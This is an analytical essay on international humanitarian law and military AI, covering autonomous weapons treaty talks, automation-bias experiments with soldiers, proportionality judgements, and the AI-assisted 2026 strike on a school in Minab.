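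Compliance by design cannot meet their demand, because they want to protect the freedom not to kill even when the law does not forbid killing. They also exclude design from their definition of meaningful human control, which requires that an operator be able to intervene at some point during target engagement. But Boutin's criticism applies to that definition, because a supervisor with an abort button and only two seconds to press it would satisfy the definition and still have little real freedom not to kill.

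Shany and Shereshevsky find some support for requiring human control in the general principles of humanitarian law, and more in human rights law. They see an important moral difference between autonomous weapons and decision-support systems, at least with regard to dignity. Boutin is more worried that the difference will disappear in practice.

### Existing law or a new treaty

Boutin proposed guiding principles that would explain what states' obligations mean for autonomous weapons, to help states enforce existing law before they consider a treaty. The principles might be developed through a process like the one that led to the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. They would not be binding in themselves, but they might become authoritative interpretations or lead to new binding rules. Technical standards and certification would supplement them.

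Human Rights Watch wanted an immediate treaty obliging states to retain meaningful human control over the use of force. The treaty would also ban weapons that by their nature lack such control and autonomous weapons that target people. The organisation argued that the drafters of existing law had no reason to require human control because they assumed only humans could apply force. It also cited the 1995 ban on blinding lasers, which states adopted even though they disagreed about whether existing law already prohibited these weapons.

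India, Russia and the United States maintained in 2021 that existing law was sufficient. Boutin also starts from existing law, but she thinks it requires a great deal of states, including that they abandon systems that cannot comply. Her proposal carries the political risk that opponents of a treaty could take it up as an alternative. When Portugal suggested a non-binding compendium of existing law in 2021, without ruling out a treaty, several opponents of a treaty took it up as a way forward, while the Philippines called it a distraction.

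The dispute reached a critical point at the weapons convention's review conference in Geneva in November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report, 50 states had asked for a strict negotiating mandate, with 25 days of talks in 2027. The United States largely preferred to let each state impose its own controls in line with humanitarian law. The campaign Stop Killer Robots, cited in Edwards's *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (2026), counted 130 countries in favour of a binding instrument and about a dozen against.

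The convention works by consensus, so any one state can block a decision. ABC News reports in *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) that the conference ended on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 and no commitment to binding rules. Løvold (2026), who works for Lex International, which supports a treaty, writes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that Russia rejected the word "negotiate" and that a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions" disappeared from the text in the last hours.

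One failed draft, which resembled Boutin's sequence, would have specified and codified existing humanitarian law on these weapons and developed further rules "where appropriate". The final text leaves open both the content and the legal status of the instrument, so states have not yet agreed even to write down what existing law requires.

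## Legal judgement and AI decision support in targeting

The Geneva talks concern weapons that select their own targets, so they leave out the "killer algorithms" discussed in Boutin's 2022 interview with the University of Amsterdam, which only make recommendations. If nobody can second-guess a recommendation that a machine draws from a million data points in five seconds, the army has in effect delegated the decision to the machine, even if a person formally makes it. National policy can have the same gap. Rosen and Anderson-Samways write in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the Pentagon's main directive on autonomy in weapons does not cover systems that recommend targets or rank a commander's options.

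The million data points are probably less of a problem than the speed. People often rely on calculations they can't repeat. A doctor can't redo the chemistry behind a blood test, but may notice that the result doesn't fit the patient and order another one. An officer who reads that a house is a command post could likewise look at recent drone footage or call someone who knows the street. That takes time and evidence that did not come from the same system. If the officer has neither, Boutin's description is accurate.

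### How soldiers respond to recommendations

In Boutin's example, nobody could carry out the check. Automation bias also affects people who could check a recommendation but don't. It can lead them to follow wrong advice, or to miss a danger because the system gave no warning. Psychologists have also found an opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, which leads people to reject advice they would have done better to follow.

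Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, tested for both tendencies in 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries, who were about the same age and had also attended university. Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or enemy from the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds they then received a suggestion, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the suggestion was right and whether they described its source as thoroughly tested.

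In the easier rounds, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, and the public did so in 9.0%. These are percentages of all trials, including those in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the researchers' statistical model predicts that a cadet would follow it about 8% of the time and a member of the public about 18%. The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the source had supposedly been tested extensively.

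Kahn and colleagues conclude that aversion was far more common than bias, because both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. That comparison is doubtful because they counted everyone who did not switch as rejecting the advice, which, judging by the number of trials, seems to include people whose first answer was already right. They acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's own answer.

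The results suggest that military training may help, but they are less relevant to Boutin's example. In the rounds that produced them, participants could compare the advice with the picture, and all had formed a view before receiving it. An officer who reads that phone records link a man to a militia may have no earlier view and nothing to compare the claim with.

Another study, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), came closer to real targeting. Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of a military targeting system. They ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Shereshevsky explains in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when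 it came from software, especially if many civilians might die. More detailed information removed the difference.

This is good evidence against the common assumption that soldiers trust machines more than people. It doesn't show that they properly examine recommendations from either, since an officer could approve a colleague's recommendation with just as little scrutiny. The participants also had no superior pressing them for more targets. Shereshevsky warns against relying too much on a single study.

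Software can also narrow a commander's choice through what it leaves off the screen, even without automation bias. According to an article in War on the Rocks (2026), this is the fault of armed forces that reward speed and apparent certainty more than deliberation. Neither experiment tested for this, because the participants only had to identify an aircraft or approve a strike.

### What "excessive" asks of a commander

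Software may be good at predicting the civilian harm expected from an attack, but the proportionality rule also requires an officer to evaluate whether that harm is "excessive". No estimate can settle that question, however much time the officer has.

Suppose the enemy directs rocket fire from a command post on the ground floor of an apartment block, and the software presents three options. The numbers are invented.

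| Option | Chance of disabling the post | Expected civilian deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Large bomb tonight | 90% | 14 |
| Small bomb tonight | 70% | 4 |
| Small bomb tomorrow at noon | 40% | 1 |

The software can calculate that the large bomb adds 20 percentage points to the chance of success and ten expected deaths, or that waiting until noon would spare three people but lower the chance of success from 70% to 40%. It can also show the possible outcomes behind an average. Four expected deaths might mean that four people will almost certainly die, or that there is a one-in-ten chance of killing 40.

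The commander has to decide whether the evidence is good enough to treat the ground floor as a military target. The duty to take precautions then favours less harmful options, provided they are feasible. Waiting until noon may be feasible if the post only coordinates supplies, but not if it is about to direct rockets at troops in the open. A commander who chooses the small bomb tonight must still judge whether four deaths would be excessive for a 70% chance of silencing the post. The software might estimate that success would save six of the commander's own soldiers. But the law sets no ratio for weighing soldiers' lives against civilians' lives, and saving those six may not be the whole military advantage.

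An engineer could set how many deaths a type of target justifies, for instance by making the system recommend any strike on a command post with fewer than five expected deaths. Somebody would then have judged four deaths acceptable without knowing what this particular post was doing.

The US military once used related limits on how many civilian deaths a commander could accept without asking a superior. These limits were meant to send difficult decisions up the chain of command and did not define what was lawful. Jessica Dorsey, a legal scholar at Utrecht University, argues that such a number can still act as an anchor, so that any lower figure starts to look acceptable. The Pentagon had dropped the limits from its doctrine by 2018.

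Dorsey and Taylor Woodcock have developed the legal argument about judgement in much more detail than Boutin has. Woodcock considers software unfit to recommend verdicts on proportionality. It generalises from past data, whereas the law requires an assessment of the case at hand. It works with quantities, although civilian harm and military advantage have no common unit. It also cannot value human life as mortal beings do. Woodcock is less categorical about software that only supplies information, such as the number of civilians in an area, but warns that it can distort a decision if the data are biased or the commander can't tell how the software reached its result.

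The point about past data has weakened, because a current language model can read a description of a particular attack and discuss what makes it unusual, which a program that matches patterns in sensor data can't do. The lack of a common unit does not depend on the technology. Engineers can test an estimate of deaths against what happened later, but they can only compare a verdict of "excessive" with the verdicts of experienced commanders, who may disagree.

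In the doctoral thesis *Human-machine (learning) interactions*, Woodcock (2026) extends the argument to legal categories and warns against confusing them with a program's classifications. This also matters for the principle of distinction, because a label such as "armed male" doesn't settle whether a man is a lawful target.

Dorsey's main addition is the argument that proportionality becomes relevant only after an army has taken all feasible precautions and still expects to harm civilians. An army that starts from an acceptable number of civilian deaths may overlook ways to avoid them. Dorsey therefore wants targeting procedures to include pauses in which people can question a recommendation, even if the pauses slow targeting.

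Boutin does not go this far in her own texts. She does not discuss proportionality in the interview, and in her article on state responsibility she says only that such rules may not be reducible to code. Her contribution is the point about delegation.

### Support or replacement

In points 6 to 8 of the Asser Institute's DILEMA Statement, Boutin and five colleagues tried to distinguish AI that supports human judgement from AI that replaces it. They accept in point 6 that AI can supplement people's cognitive and analytical abilities, but reserve some decisions for human judgement. In point 7, they ask how humans and machines together affect military decisions and compliance with the law, and reject comparisons between the performance of the two. In point 8, they call for human-defined criteria for targeting people and warn that using algorithms to identify human targets can increase the risk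 of unlawful attacks.

In the apartment block example, a system that estimates the deaths is supporting legal judgement, but it would be replacing that judgement if it decided that four deaths are not excessive. The distinction is less clear if the system leaves out the noon option for scoring poorly, or shows the small bomb in green.

Villar, in *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line*, distinguishes systems that merely display information, leaving the user to assess it, from systems that generate target profiles, which give the officer a conclusion without the context needed to question it. This distinction would be easier to apply, because an army could find out before buying a system which of these it does. It is a useful warning sign, but it doesn't settle whether anyone exercised judgement. A map that shows only phones linked to suspected militants merely displays information, yet most of the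 selecting has already been done. And an officer with an hour to spare and access to the original footage could make a real assessment of a target that software had generated.

Testing what the person can do is probably better. Bode (2026), a professor of international relations, described human control as nominal when people lack the time, information or cognitive capacity to perform their role. Bode recommended that users be able to challenge a system's output and compare it with other intelligence, and that armed forces keep records of how they use such systems.

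Armies could check this in exercises by mixing known errors into the recommendations, much as Kahn and colleagues did, and counting how many the officers catch. If officers approve the errors as readily as the correct recommendations, the system has replaced their judgement, even if the procedure leaves the decision to them. This test works for identifying targets, where there is a right answer. For proportionality, an inspector could at most ask whether the commander can give reasons that go beyond the recommendation.

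### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. A UN mission reported 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the US strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

US forces were using the Maven Smart System, a platform that combines intelligence data and helps to identify targets. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that, in an earlier demonstration, an Army corps used Maven to do with 20 people what had required 2,000 in 2003. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that Maven helped the attackers strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war. That averages about one every 86 seconds,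 but many teams work in parallel and may have prepared targets long before the war, so the average doesn't show how long anyone spent on the school.

The underlying error seems fairly clear. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) explains that the site had changed, but the military had not adequately updated its intelligence record. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target. It also reported, citing officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review, that investigators had found outdated satellite images, staff cuts and overreliance on AI. These details come secondhand from a partisan newsletter article, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026). Its headline overstates the findings it describes, in which AI was one of several causes.

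Much less is known about the human role. On 11 March Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, wrote that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". This was a general assurance, not an account of what happened in Minab. In October, when the Pentagon had still not published its inquiry, the retired general David Petraeus said he believed a human had made the final decision there. Neither statement establishes who approved the target, how long the approval took or whether that person saw a recent image of the site.

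Even if somebody approved the strike, they may have done so without real judgement, which is Boutin's concern. But an outdated record could also have misled officers working from a paper list. To show that Maven made the error more likely, investigators would have to find out whether analysts stopped making checks they used to make.

Early reports from the war in Gaza said that Israeli operators had only seconds to assess people flagged by a system called Lavender. Kahn and colleagues think this was probably incorrect, and that the use of Lavender reflected the levels of confidence that commanders had accepted. If so, the most important human judgement came earlier, when commanders decided which levels to accept.

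### Does it matter who judges?

A critic could object that the law exists to protect civilians, who gain nothing from being killed by a human's decision rather than a machine's. The proportionality rule partly answers this, because it requires a court to ask what a reasonable commander would have concluded from the available information. But a reasonable commander may rely on a good tool, and states do not agree that the law requires a human to select and engage targets. The legal case for making a human answerable for the assessment is therefore stronger than the case for having a human carry out every part of it.

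Kevin Jon Heller goes further than this critic and expects fighting with machines to eventually be more humane than fighting with soldiers. Klonowska and Woodcock object to the comparison itself. According to the Asser Institute's *[New publication] Rhetoric and regulation* (2025), they argue that common measures of speed and accuracy create misleading expectations, because AI changes how an army conducts targeting.

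One such change is in the number of targets. In Shereshevsky's illustration, human analysts find 100 legitimate targets in a year, while an AI system generates 50 a day, or 18,250 a year. Suppose that ten of every 100 targets the analysts propose are wrong, compared with one of every 100 the system proposes. The system would still produce about 180 wrong targets a year, compared with about ten from the analysts. If the army attacked them all, the more accurate method would lead to many more mistakes.

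Shereshevsky and Yuval Shany are also concerned about targets that AI identifies correctly. Armies have often left lawful targets alone because they lacked the capacity to attack them, and software removes that limit. As a remedy, they consider presuming that an AI-assisted strike is illegal if civilian harm exceeds a fixed threshold. Dorsey worries that commanders will treat numerical limits as permission for any harm below them, and the presumption would help only if they did not. Shereshevsky admits that the argument is theoretical, and that armies might cause as much destruction without such systems.

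Heller's prediction can't be dismissed, though. Kahn and colleagues recall that in 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification. A rule that always preferred human judgement would not have saved the passengers. Point 7 of the DILEMA Statement also can't exclude every comparison, because to find out whether people and software together comply better with the law, an army has to compare them with people who work without the software.

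Anna Greipl, in research at the Graduate Institute in Geneva, suggests that the debate on military AI may be stuck because humanitarian law assumes a humanistic and anthropocentric idea of the human. Greipl proposes rethinking this idea using posthumanist theory, which challenges the sharp separation between people and their technology.

Commanders are often tired and interrupted when they weigh facts, and they depend on staff, lawyers and software. Woodcock's account allows for much of this, because it treats legal reasoning as a practice that commanders share with their teams. A legal standard can also be higher than what people usually achieve. If the pace of an operation makes the standard impossible to meet, a state can slow the operation down, whereas lowering the standard would leave civilians with less protection.

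Bode sees agency as distributed between humans and machines in varying degrees, which is hard to reconcile with Boutin's reluctance to treat AI as an agent. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* places different ways of working with AI on a spectrum, according to how much room they leave for human or machine agency. Bode also warns that the person at the end of the process may take the blame for a decision they had little influence over.

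But Bode still wants people to exercise real agency over decisions in war, so the disagreement is mostly about how to describe the problem. Software can influence a decision without sharing responsibility for it. A commander may learn nearly everything they know about a target from a machine and still be the one who must give reasons for the attack. Demanding those reasons is fair only if the army gave the commander enough time and information to form them.
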